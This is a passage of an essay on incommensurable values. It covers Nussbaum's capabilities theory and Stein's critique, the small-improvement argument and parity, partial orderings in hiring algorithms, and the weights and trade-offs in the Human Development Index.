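| At least one option wrongs nobody | Replacing a test that screen readers can't open | Choosing between two good careers |
| Every option wrongs somebody | Eteocles's choice | The tragic choices Sen describes |

People often rank unlike goods. A council may decide that a clinic is more urgent than a library, and most residents may agree. Such rankings are compatible with Nussbaum's argument, because she claims only that the better choice can leave an obligation unmet. Suppose a man owes two friends £100 each and has only £100. One friend needs it for rent and the other for a holiday. He should obviously pay the first, but he still owes the second £100.

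The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that philosophers also call values incommensurable when no general ranking between them exists. Nussbaum does not need that stronger claim. She can let someone turn a ranking into numbers, giving 2 to the better option and 1 to the worse. Eteocles's choice would then get the same pair of numbers as a choice between a working test and a broken one. The numbers would rank the options correctly in both cases without showing that only Eteocles's choice is tragic. A measure would need a separate entry to record the wrong involved in his choice.

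Nussbaum came to these questions through Greek literature and philosophy. According to The New York Review of Books, her book *The Fragility of Goodness* moves from Greek tragedy to Plato and then Aristotle. On her reading, Plato believed that values are commensurable, as modern utilitarians do. In *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (Nussbaum and Hursthouse, 1984), she argues that people who lived by this belief would make different decisions and would also feel love, fear and grief differently. If what I loved in a friend were an amount of something that other people also had, I could replace him and stop grieving. Aristotle, by contrast, denied that all good things share one property. *Six Views of a View of a View of the Good* cites his remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that goodness, like being, has several meanings. But he may not reliably support the case against common scales,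 because *Good Bad Better Worse* finds that he also seems to treat values as commensurable. It leaves open at first whether the inconsistency is real or only verbal.

### Stein's utilitarian critique

Utilitarians give resources to whoever will gain the most welfare from them. The legal scholar Mark Stein (2009) argues in *Nussbaum* that Martha Nussbaum's theory is least plausible where it departs furthest from this rule.

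Stein objects mainly to the cost of Nussbaum's view, which he reads as giving people below a threshold absolute priority over every interest above it. Some people will die young whatever anyone does, so they can never reach the threshold for life. But another doctor, hospital or research project could nearly always extend their lives a little, or slightly raise the chance of a cure. Stein calls their claims to this help insatiable entitlements. Because these claims come first and never end, a government would have to keep taxing everything above the thresholds until higher taxes stopped raising more money. The philosopher Peter Singer makes the same point about a society with only one person below the minimum, which would have to spend everything it could on her before spending anything to improve other people's lives.

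In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2004) describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read. Nussbaum accepts that Sesha can't reach every threshold, but refuses to set lower ones for her, because that would make it too easy for a society to give up on expensive help. Stein quotes Sesha's mother, who recalls that an early teaching programme produced wonderful progress for five months and much less after several years. At some point the money would do far more for someone else, but absolute priority for people below the threshold includes no rule for when a society may stop.

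Stein also objects that Nussbaum has no principle for choosing between people who are all below a threshold. In his example, a government can help A, or B, or both C and D.

| Person | Years short of a normal lifespan without help | Years short with help | Total years gained | Principle that favours helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | The largest gain |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | Priority to the worst-off |
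| C and D | 2 each | 0 each | 4 | The most people at the threshold |

Nussbaum has said that when a nation can't bring everyone up to the thresholds, what to do next is a practical question, not one of justice. Stein finds this unbelievable. Deciding who gets a scarce organ is surely a question of justice, and patients who need one are usually below any reasonable threshold for health.

Stein is right that this is a gap, but it doesn't come from the plurality of goods. The example concerns only length of life, so one number describes each person's position. A theory that measured only life expectancy would still need a rule for choosing between A, B, and C and D. Stein is more troubled by Nussbaum's rules than by her measure, and would much rather maximise capabilities than guarantee everyone a minimum of welfare.

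*Creating Capabilities*, which appeared two years after Stein's essay, contains two partial replies. Nussbaum says that a society should start moving people closer to a threshold even if it can't yet get them over it. For example, a country that can't afford secondary education for everyone should first equalise access to primary school. She also borrows an idea from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, that some capabilities are "fertile" because they promote others. In her example, a loan allowed Vasanti, a poor woman in Gujarat, to stay away from an abusive husband, earn a living and take part in politics. Scarce money should often go to capabilities like this, or to removing "corrosive" disadvantages, such as domestic violence, that damage many parts of a life.

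This helps with many real budgets. If a loan improves five capabilities and an equally expensive programme improves only one of those five, by no more than the loan does, the loan dominates. But this doesn't settle Stein's example, which involves a single capability. It also brings Nussbaum closer to Stein's position, because she would be favouring one use of money for the amount of good it does. Stein thinks she already reasons this way. She supports costly one-to-one teaching for disabled children in rich countries but recommends universal primary education for poor ones. Since the disabled children are below the thresholds in both places, he concludes that she must be comparing benefits.

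Nussbaum's best reply to the objection about cost is probably to weaken the priority she gives to claims below the threshold. She could treat them as very strong without putting them ahead of every other interest. She would have to withdraw some firm statements, including her demand that policies deliver the central capabilities to "each and every person". But she could keep her argument against a common scale, which requires that plenty of one good does not cancel a shortfall in another. A society can accept that and still decide that it can't make up the whole shortfall.

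The insatiable entitlements cause more trouble for the tragic question. Nussbaum treats conflict between capabilities as a sign that a society has gone wrong, provided its thresholds are sensible. If Stein is right that some people will always be below a threshold, such conflicts will exist even in a society that has done nothing wrong, and policies like school meals won't remove them. Nussbaum could say that the tragic question is worth asking when someone can act on the answer, but that is a more modest claim than hers.

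Stein argues that if every interest below a threshold takes priority over every interest above it, then Nussbaum has put them on a single scale after all. Her theory forbids sacrificing basic emotional health for extra job opportunities, but it requires sacrificing extra emotional health to bring someone up to the minimum for employment. In his view, she forbids the first trade because of the threshold, not because the goods are incommensurable. The same ban would apply to trades within one capability, such as taking basic health care from one person to give another more than the minimum.

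Stein is right about how much the thresholds matter. But an order of priority isn't a common scale in the sense Nussbaum rejects, since no amount of extra employment equals a given lack of emotional health. The ban on taking one person's basic health care protects individuals from each other, which is a separate matter from combining the goods in one life. Stein has shown that Nussbaum ranks some claims above others, which her account of Eteocles allows.

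Utilitarians also have to show that their own scale works. Nussbaum shares Sen's worry that the situation of people who have adapted to hardship looks less urgent on a scale of welfare. Stein accepts this result. He imagines two countries with equally sexist laws. In one, women are miserable and try to leave, while in the other they have largely adapted. If outsiders can put pressure on only one government, he thinks they should help the miserable women first. He may well be right, but he uses two measures to describe the case, the laws and the misery. A reader who saw only the welfare scores would not know that women in both countries lacked the same rights.

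A final objection challenges the premise about shortfalls. Stein, drawing on work by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, points out that people might want to make the trades that Nussbaum rules out. Suppose Ana would accept less than the minimum of play in return for extra education, and Ben would prefer the reverse. If a government insists on both minimums, each could be less satisfied than if they had received the money and chosen for themselves. Nussbaum can reply that the thresholds apply to opportunities, so Ana can study all weekend as long as she remains free to stop. This reply works less well for anything that costs money. If the state gives Ana enough to buy health insurance and she spends it on a course, it is unclear whether she has had the capability for health all along. Stein doesn't press the point, because he too prefers universal health coverage to cash.

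## Can goods be compared without a common measure?

People often rank things that can't be measured in a common unit. Mozart was more creative than someone who makes plaster copies of garden ornaments, but nobody can say whether he was ten times or a thousand times more creative. Nussbaum can accept rankings like this, since she objects only to a common scale. But some pairs of options seem impossible even to rank, which is a problem for any measure that gives each option one number.

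Two goods are incommensurable if they can't be measured on a common scale. They are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison of their value holds. Incomparable goods are always incommensurable, because a common scale would rank them. But incommensurable goods can still be comparable, as the example of Mozart and the gnome-maker shows.

Different kinds of goods aren't always hard to choose between. Someone who doesn't know how to trade health against music in general will still choose treatment for a serious illness over a concert ticket. The relevant question is whether a well-informed person can be unable to rank particular options, given how much of each good they offer.

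### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better to her, but the small-improvement argument gives a reason to doubt that they are equally good. Suppose the legal career pays £60,000 a year and the firm offers another £500. If the two careers were equally good, the raise would make the legal career the better one, yet she may still not judge it better than the musical career.

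1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with the extra £500 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers were not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. If both careers score 70 and the extra money raises the legal career to 71, it now scores higher than the musical career, which contradicts the third step. Giving the original careers different scores doesn't help, because one would then be better and the first step would be false.

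Options that are truly equal pass this test. Most people are indifferent between a £10 note and two £5 notes, and adding a penny to either side would make them prefer that side. The argument doesn't imply that music is priceless, because an extra £500,000 a year might well make the legal career better. It requires only that some improvements are too small to determine which career is better.

Much of the debate concerns the third step, which requires that the better-paid legal career is in fact not better. It is easy to confuse this with being unable to tell whether it is better.

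### Incomparability, parity, vagueness and ignorance

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the careers are incomparable. He doesn't think this makes the choice irrational, because the person choosing has good reasons for each career and can act on either set.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, also accepts the argument but thinks that the careers are comparable. In her view, they are neither better, worse nor equally good, but stand in a fourth relation that she calls parity, or being "on a par". Her main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him.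 Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

This argument resembles an old puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but a man who loses all his hairs one by one ends up bald. Comparability might also disappear over a series of small steps, even if no single step seems to remove it.

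John Broome thinks vagueness explains hard comparisons. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting a man's hairs won't settle them. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If so, the claim that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one could be neither true nor false, whereas the third step requires it to be false.

Broome also argues that a vague ranking can't contain a real gap, meaning a zone where neither option is better. Imagine a row of legal careers, each paying slightly more than the last. The musical career is better than the first few and worse than the last few. Suppose there is a zone in the middle where neither career is better. The upper edge of this zone is surely vague, so for some legal career near the edge, it is false that music is better and indeterminate whether law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if "music is better" is false and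 "law is better" is not false, then "law is better" is true. The case is therefore not indeterminate, and the edge is not vague. Broome concludes that the zone and its vague edge can't both exist, and he rejects the zone. His argument depends entirely on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to it.

A fourth group of philosophers thinks that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but we don't know enough to say which. This is often true of careers, since nobody knows at twenty how either will turn out. The explanation is less convincing when the missing facts are hard to name. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, describes Chang asking the interviewer to compare the chocolate pudding he was eating with strawberry ice cream. He couldn't say which he would pick, although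 he knew both desserts and was the best authority on his own taste.

Each explanation has a different implication for a score.

| Explanation | How the two careers are related | What is wrong with giving each career one score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | They have no relation in value | Any two scores invent a ranking or a tie |
| Parity | They are on a par, which is a fourth relation | Equal scores suggest that £500 would settle the choice, and unequal scores make one career better |
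| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which of the three usual relations holds | The scores reflect one way of making "better" precise, when others are as good |
| Ignorance | One career is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Nothing in principle, though the scores may be mistaken |

We can't tell from the small-improvement argument alone which of these explanations is right, but someone designing a measure doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree. If the problem is ignorance, the designer needs more data and a realistic margin of error. On the other three explanations, no pair of scores would be uniquely correct, even for an analyst with perfect information.

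### Orderings that no score can represent

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have three people. Income is split 60%, 20% and 20% in North, and 50%, 40% and 10% in South. By one common test, a distribution is more equal than another if transfers from richer people to poorer ones could produce it from the other. This test doesn't rank North and South, because the richest and the poorest person both have a smaller share in South than in North.

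Two standard scores rank North and South in opposite orders. The sum of the squared shares, which is higher when shares are less equal, is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44 for North and 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42 for South, so North is less equal by this score. Shannon entropy, which is higher when shares are more equal, is about 0.950 for North and 0.943 for South, which makes South less equal. Both scores agree with the transfer test on every pair that the test ranks.

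The figures come from *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021), which uses them as probabilities instead of incomes. Hack and colleagues prove that no real-valued score can exactly represent an ordering that leaves even one pair of options unranked, because such a score ranks every pair. They add that maximising a suitable score, such as entropy, always finds an option that no other option beats in the ordering, but may miss other unbeaten options. An official who used entropy to choose the more equal country would pick North without learning that the transfer test doesn't rank the two countries.

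A set of scores can represent an incomplete ordering. One option ranks at least as high as another when it scores at least as high on every score in the set. If each option scores higher than the other on at least one score, the pair is unranked, and if they tie on every score, they are equal. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such a set as a group of people with complete rankings who act only when they are unanimous. A single person's set might contain a score for every trade-off between salary and musical fulfilment that she considers reasonable.

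Evren and Ok developed the theory of these sets of scores in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (2011). *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits them with showing that such a set exists for every ordering that is transitive and ranks each option at least as high as itself. The proof uses one score for each option *x*, which assigns 1 to every option ranked at least as high as *x* and 0 to every other option.

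- If *b* ranks at least as high as *a*, then *b* also ranks at least as high as everything that *a* does. So *b* gets a 1 wherever *a* gets one, and no score puts *a* above *b*.
- If *b* does not rank at least as high as *a*, the score made for *a* gives *a* a 1 and *b* a 0, so the scores are not unanimous in favour of *b*.

This recipe needs as many scores as there are options, so the result doesn't guarantee that two or three indicators will be enough. A set of scores can show that a pair is unranked, but it can't separate parity from incomparability, because both appear as disagreement between the scores.

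Some complete orderings have no real-valued score either. A lexicographic ordering works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. For example, a society might rank policies by liberty and use income only to break ties. This ranks every pair of policies, but *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) notes that no utility function can represent such an ordering on the plane.

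To see why, let liberty and income each take any value from 0 to 1. At every level of liberty, the policy with an income of 1 must score higher than the policy with an income of 0, so there is a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels of liberty can't overlap, because a policy with more liberty always scores higher. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more levels of liberty between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no single score can rank all the policies this way.

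This failure matters less in practice, because measuring in whole steps removes it. If liberty has whole-number levels from 0 to 10 and income from 0 to 99, the formula 100 × liberty + income always gives the right order, since one level of liberty outweighs the largest possible difference in income. Whole steps don't help with North and South, because a single score can't leave two options unranked, however it is rounded or rescaled.

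### Do choices reveal a common measure?

A sceptic might reply that people make these choices every day, so they must have a rate of exchange even if they prefer not to state it. Suppose a government pays £2 million for a crash barrier that will save one life but refuses to pay £5 million for another that would also save one. It appears to value a life at between £2 million and £5 million. The trade-off remains even if the government refuses to write the number down, and voters will find a hidden number harder to criticise.

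The last point is a good reason to publish the trade-offs that decisions imply. But anyone who infers a common scale from a choice is assuming what they need to prove. Economists can calculate a utility function from someone's choices if her preferences are complete and transitive, and the small-improvement argument is a challenge to completeness. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a person who chooses one city over another for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. Her booking alone doesn't show which of these happened.

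Choices also don't always fit one rate. If the government in the example later rejected a £1 million vaccine programme that would save one life, no single value could explain all three decisions. The decisions alone don't show whether this is a mistake or whether there is a range of acceptable values within which officials pick differently on different days.

A choice also doesn't require one option to be best. Sen distinguishes optimisation, choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, from maximisation, choosing an option when no alternative is better. Neither career in Raz's example is at least as good as the other, so the person can't optimise, but she can maximise by choosing either one.

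### Losing money by changing careers

Maximisation has a drawback, however. Suppose Maya earns £40,000 as a clarinettist and can't rank this career against a job as a lawyer. She also can't rank the legal job against a musical career that pays £39,000, because a £1,000 difference is too small to decide between them.

1. Maya gives up the £40,000 musical career for the legal job. Neither is better, so she may.
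2. She gives up the legal job for the £39,000 musical career. Again neither is better, so she may.
3. She pays £500 to return to the £40,000 musical career, which is clearly better than the one she has.

Maya is back where she started with £500 less, and she could repeat the swaps. A person with a complete and transitive ranking would never do this. If the first two swaps were exact ties, the musical careers at £40,000 and £39,000 would have to be equally good, and she would not pay to move from one to the other.

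Nien-hê Hsieh replies that a career needs commitment to succeed, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons not to keep switching. This is persuasive about careers, but less so about shares or holiday bookings, which people can swap without spoiling them.

Broome gives a more general answer. When Maya chose law over the better musical career, she also rejected every worse one, and she should stand by that decision unless she repudiates it. He allows that she can change her mind and end up worse off without being irrational, but it would be puzzling for her to endorse both decisions at the same time. Chang answers that Maya can give herself a new reason by committing to one of the careers. Once she commits to law, it is no longer on a par with music for her.

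Maya's incomplete preferences permit the first two swaps but don't require them, so she can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. This rule would stop her at the second step. Some people will find it odd that her choice depends on her past ones, since a stranger with the same legal job and the same tastes could accept the offer she must refuse. Still, the rule shows that people without a complete ranking don't have to lose money. A computer system could follow the same rule if it kept a record of the options it had given up.

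### Alex, Bill and Connie

Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges*, apply this debate to recruitment. In their example, a technology company wants to hire an ethicist and has three outstanding candidates. Alex and Bill are philosophers with well-cited publications on technology ethics. Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethical development at leading companies. A machine learning system ranks Alex slightly ahead of Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. Can it also rank Alex against Connie?

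Sahlgren and Laitinen describe three stances. Eliminativists think that, for any two candidates, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that only ignorance makes the comparison seem puzzling. They have no objection in principle to a system that gives Alex 0.90 and Bill 0.89 for "hiring-worthiness", as long as the developers have defined the term well and the model measures it accurately.

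People who accept parity would say that Alex is better than Bill but on a par with Connie. Software can't treat parity as a tie. If Alex published another paper, the improved Alex would be better than the original, but both could be on a par with Connie. This is impossible with ordinary ties, because two candidates who tie with Connie must tie with each other. The system would therefore have to produce a partial ordering.

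The third stance is Hsieh's idea that some values are "clumpy", like the grades teachers give essays. If the top grade covers every score from 0.85 upwards, Alex and Bill both get it and are exactly equal as candidates, even though their scores differ. An employer could use two broad grades for a first screening and finer ones later.

The stances respond differently to the small-improvement argument. Eliminativists reject the claim that neither candidate is better. On the clumpy view, the second step fails because one more paper may not make Alex a better candidate. Only supporters of parity accept every step. Clumpiness is the easiest of these ideas to build into existing software, because a grade is still a single score that ranks every pair. But a candidate with 0.851 gets the top grade and one with 0.849 doesn't, so a great deal depends on where the boundaries are. Clumpiness also ignores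 small differences that seem real. If Bill were slightly worse than Alex in every respect, an employer would have good reason to prefer Alex, even if they shared a grade.

The stances lead to different views of positive action, the practice of favouring a candidate from an underrepresented group. Finnish law allows this among applicants who have "roughly the same qualifications". Suppose a man scores 0.90 and a woman scores 0.89. An eliminativist would say that the woman is slightly less qualified, so the employer would have to justify choosing her by some other value, such as equity. If the two share a grade or are on a par, the employer can choose her without hiring a less qualified candidate.

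Sahlgren and Laitinen argue that common technical fixes don't match this legal idea. If an employer uses separate pass marks or separate models for men and women, it no longer assesses everyone by the same criteria. Another method accepts rejected candidates from the underrepresented group if they are close to the pass mark. This keeps one model and one pass mark, but it can't compare two candidates for a single job, which the law requires the employer to do.

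A similar problem affects individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Developers need a formula for how similar two people are. Another paper would increase the calculated distance between Alex and Connie, but it might not affect which of them deserves the job. Sahlgren and Laitinen think people have to judge which differences matter, and suggest using a diverse group of judges so that they don't all share the same biases.

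### Should machines refer hard choices to people?

Chang thinks that AI systems should recognise when options are on a par and ask people to decide. In the New Statesman (2021), she objected that AI designers treat values like lengths or weights, although no single unit measures both playing with a puppy and holding a newborn baby. She also objected that they assume one option must be better or both equally good, which leaves out parity. Her proposal depends on the second objection, which doesn't follow from the first, since a lexicographic ordering ranks every pair of options without any rate of exchange between the goods.

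In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said that a person facing a hard choice can either commit or drift. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which makes that option more valuable, while drifting means choosing without doing so. She thinks machines can't commit on our behalf. A system might correctly predict that a company would commit to industry experience and choose Connie, but if nobody at the company had made that commitment, the system would be acting on a value the company didn't hold.

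This is also why Chang argues, in *Human in the Loop!*, that the relation between two options never justifies a coin flip when they are on a par, though it can when they are incomparable or when the choice between them is uncertain or vague. A system could therefore toss a coin if Raz is right about Alex and Connie, but should bring people together to decide if Chang is right.

*The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a modest one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. One focus is recruitment, where the system would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee, and the committee's answer would shape both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also working on an app that uses a language model to help people with their own hard choices.

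The obvious objection is that people often use machines because they can't make every decision themselves. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which might face many hard choices on one journey. Handing each of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause a crash. Wang adds that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to recognise hard choices. The objection seems decisive for cars. It is much weaker in recruitment, where a committee can spend a week choosing between Alex and Connie. However, an employer with 10,000 applicants could not discuss every pair that its system left unranked.

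Cherwell's interviewer raised a different doubt, that a system without parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the parents' idea of a life. Chang admits her alternative will be expensive.

The comparison works well for choices about one's own life, but in recruitment the committee makes the commitment and the applicants live with the result. Connie has no more say when a committee commits to academic research than when an algorithm does. Referring hard choices to a committee could even make discrimination harder to see. If a committee chose the man in 90 of 100 hard choices between a man and a woman, it could defend each decision by pointing out that neither candidate was better, and the pattern would be visible only across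 all the decisions together.

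## What is lost when indicators of well-being are combined into an index?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries with a formula, the Human Development Index (HDI). The HDI is a composite index, meaning one score calculated from several indicators, and it combines health, education and income. The 2010 edition scored 169 countries, which allowed 14,196 pairs of countries to be compared at once. A committee can spend a week on a hard choice between two job candidates, but nobody could discuss that many pairs.

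UNDP launched the Human Development Index in 1990 as a rival to national income per person, then the standard measure of development. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq led the work, and Amartya Sen was part of his group. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, quote ul Haq's objection to any measure that "values a gun several hundred times more than a bottle of milk". Ul Haq wanted one number because national income was one number. Sen had doubts about reducing human development to a single figure, but he later recalled becoming convinced that a table of separate indicators would never get as much attention.

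The simple rival did show something that income hid. In 2010, Saudi Arabia had about $2,000 more income per person than the Czech Republic, but Czechs lived longer and could expect more schooling, so the Czech Republic had a much higher HDI. (The search for alternatives to national income continues, and the United Nations published another report on it in 2026.)

### From three indicators to one number

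UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain the current formula with figures for Benin.

1. Each indicator has a minimum and a maximum, known as goalposts. A country's index is its distance above the minimum as a share of the whole range. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years gives (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.628.
2. Education has two indicators, the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that a child starting school can expect. Benin scores 0.213 and 0.578, and the ordinary average is 0.396.
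3. Income runs from $100 to $75,000 per person. UNDP takes logarithms, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. Benin's $3,806 gives 0.550.
4. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three results, which is the cube root of their product. For Benin, it is 0.515.

Until 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three results in the last step. Changing the type of mean can reverse a ranking.

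| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Even | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With the arithmetic mean, a country that loses 0.1 on education can make it up by gaining 0.1 on health, however bad its schools already are. Economists call this perfect substitutability. With the geometric mean, proportional changes matter instead. If the uneven country's education score fell from 0.4 to 0.3, health alone could not make up for it, because the health score would have to rise from 0.9 to 1.2, which is above the maximum. Klugman and Kovacevic defend the change by pointing out that access to education means little to someone who is starving. They also like that rankings by geometric mean stay the same if an analyst multiplies all the scores on one indicator by a constant.

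The new formula only partly answers Nussbaum's argument that plenty of one good does not make up for a shortage of another. A high score now has to be higher to offset a low one, but it still can. If the uneven country raises its income score from 0.80 to 0.88, it overtakes the even country again, although its education score is still 0.4. Compensation is impossible only when a score is zero, because the whole index is then zero.

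Countries can have the same score for very different reasons. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Brunei and Kazakhstan both score 0.837, and life expectancy is about 75 years in each. Income per person is $75,827 in Brunei and $30,989 in Kazakhstan, but adults average 9.3 years of schooling in Brunei and 12.5 in Kazakhstan. In the score, Brunei's higher income offsets Kazakhstan's additional schooling. UNDP prints these figures next to the score, but someone who sees only the ranking in a newspaper can't tell how the two countries differ.

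### The price of a year of life

An index that combines income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, whether or not anyone meant to set one. The price is the extra income that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. For the current HDI, it works out as follows:

price = income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

For Benin, this gives about $340. For Kazakhstan, it gives about $3,270.

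The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated these prices for the 2010 index. His *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) reports much more extreme results.

| Country | Implied price of a year of life | Share of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 | Less than 0.3% |
| Liberia | $5.51 | 1.7% |
| The richest countries | About $9,000 | About 10% |

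On these figures, Zimbabwe could have improved its HDI with a policy that cut life expectancy by a year and raised average income by 52 cents. The highest implied price of a year of life was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's.

Zimbabwe's figure is so low partly because its income was close to the minimum, which was then $163. For a country with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, the 2010 formula values a year of life at about $0.50. With a minimum of $100, the value would be $3.69. With the 2010 goalposts and the old arithmetic mean, it would be about $18. Ravallion likewise found that the switch to the geometric mean, and not the new goalposts alone, caused the large fall in the value placed on a year of life in poor countries. The geometric mean gives most weight to whatever a country has least of. In the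 poorest countries, that was income, so a little extra money could make up for a large drop in life expectancy.

The dispute had already begun on blogs. In *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), Aid Watch complained that the new formula penalised countries with very low incomes but decent health and schooling, which earlier reports had celebrated. Francisco Rodríguez, the head of research for the reports, replied for UNDP in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the index measured capabilities, not the value that anyone places on a life. He argued that the huge differences in price show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He also calculated that the switch lowered Africa's average HDI from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average, a change he considered small.

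Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that every composite index contains trade-offs, because the trade-offs are the ratios between its weights. UNDP had dropped the old formula because of its trade-offs, so it could not consistently call the new formula's trade-offs irrelevant.

Rodríguez is right that $0.51 is not what a Zimbabwean would pay for another year of life, or what UNDP thinks a life is worth. His explanation works reasonably well for rich countries but less well for poor ones, because how much a longer life raises the HDI depends on income. Suppose two countries score 0.5 for health and 0.5 for education, but one scores 0.8 for income and the other 0.01. If life expectancy rises by 6.5 years in both, their health scores rise to 0.6. The richer country's HDI then rises by 0.037 and the poorer country's by about 0.009. It is hard to see why poverty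 should make 6.5 years of life count for a quarter as much in a measure of capabilities, though it may well make schooling less useful, as Klugman and Kovacevic suggest.

A better defence of the Human Development Index (HDI) is that its rankings are sensible even if its trade-offs between indicators aren't. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compares it with Ravallion's preferred alternative, a family of indices developed by Chakravarty. The methods mostly rank countries the same way, and where they differ, the paper finds that the HDI's results arguably fit the HDI's purpose better. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs while the HDI produces more sensible rankings, and develops an index meant to avoid both problems.

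Which of these matters more depends on how the index is used. Someone who wants a rough ranking can accept odd values for the indicators, but a finance minister choosing between a clinic and a road can't, because the value the index gives a year of life might decide the choice. The minister also has reason to be wary of the HDI on schools. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) finds that the HDI values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

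### Who chooses the weights?

The Human Development Index gives health, education and income equal weights, which is itself a value judgement that the three matter equally. It gives everything else a weight of zero. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes bodily safety, political participation and play, and people in a country can lose any of these without changing its score, unless the loss also affects health, schooling or income.

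Equal weights don't fully determine how much each indicator counts, because the goalposts (the minimum and maximum values used to scale each indicator) also matter. For example, an index of only health and income might compare country A, which has a life expectancy of 60 years and an income score of 0.60, with country B, which has a life expectancy of 70 years and an income score of 0.45.

| Minimum life expectancy | A's geometric mean | B's geometric mean | Higher score |
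|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.61 | 0.59 | A |
| 40 years | 0.52 | 0.55 | B |

UNDP starts its life expectancy scale at 20 years because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century. This is a reasonable starting point, but it has nothing to do with how much ten years of life should count relative to income.

Decancq and Lugo (2013), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing*, survey eight ways of setting weights, which they sort into three classes.

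*Data-driven* methods take the weights from patterns in the indicators. Some may give more weight to indicators that rise and fall together. If income, schooling and electricity supply move together across countries but political freedom doesn't, freedom could get a low weight because it is weakly correlated with the others, which isn't evidence that it matters less.

*Normative* methods set the weights by somebody's judgement, such as a decision to weight all indicators equally or the opinions of experts. Market prices can also serve as weights, but many important goods have no market price, and Nussbaum's comparison between motorcycle helmets and votes shows why willingness to pay can mislead.

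*Hybrid* methods combine data with people's own values. Researchers can ask people how much each good matters, or estimate how strongly each one affects reported life satisfaction. This gives the public a say, but Sen's worry about people who have learned to want little still applies. If women who were never allowed to study report that schooling makes no difference to their satisfaction, the method will give schooling a low weight.

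None of these methods removes the need for a value judgement, though some make it harder to see. An earlier paper, Decancq and Lugo's *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, proposes three principles: weights should be clear enough for the public to examine, be set with the resulting trade-offs in mind, and respect people's preferences. The HDI does well on clarity, since anyone can look up its weights, but badly on trade-offs, which according to Ravallion its reports had never explicitly discussed in twenty years.

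### What a dashboard can hide

An analyst who distrusts weights might publish a dashboard, which reports each indicator separately. This avoids having to set a price on a year of life, but a dashboard can also lose important information.

Suppose two towns each have 100 people. In both, 50 people lack health care and 50 lack schooling. In Northtown, the same 50 people lack both, and the other 50 lack neither. In Southtown, 50 people lack only health care and the other 50 lack only schooling. A dashboard showing the total for each indicator would be identical for the two towns. Adding across people before combining the indicators therefore hides how many people lack both.

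UNDP has the same difficulty with a version of the HDI that lowers a country's score for inequality between its people. UNDP writes in its technical notes that the adjusted index "does not capture overlapping inequalities". To record whether the same people fare badly in health, education and income, researchers would need all the data about each person from a single survey, and many countries don't have such a survey.

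The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that starts with individuals and so keeps track of the overlap.

1. Set a minimum for each indicator, and record which minimums each person fails to reach.
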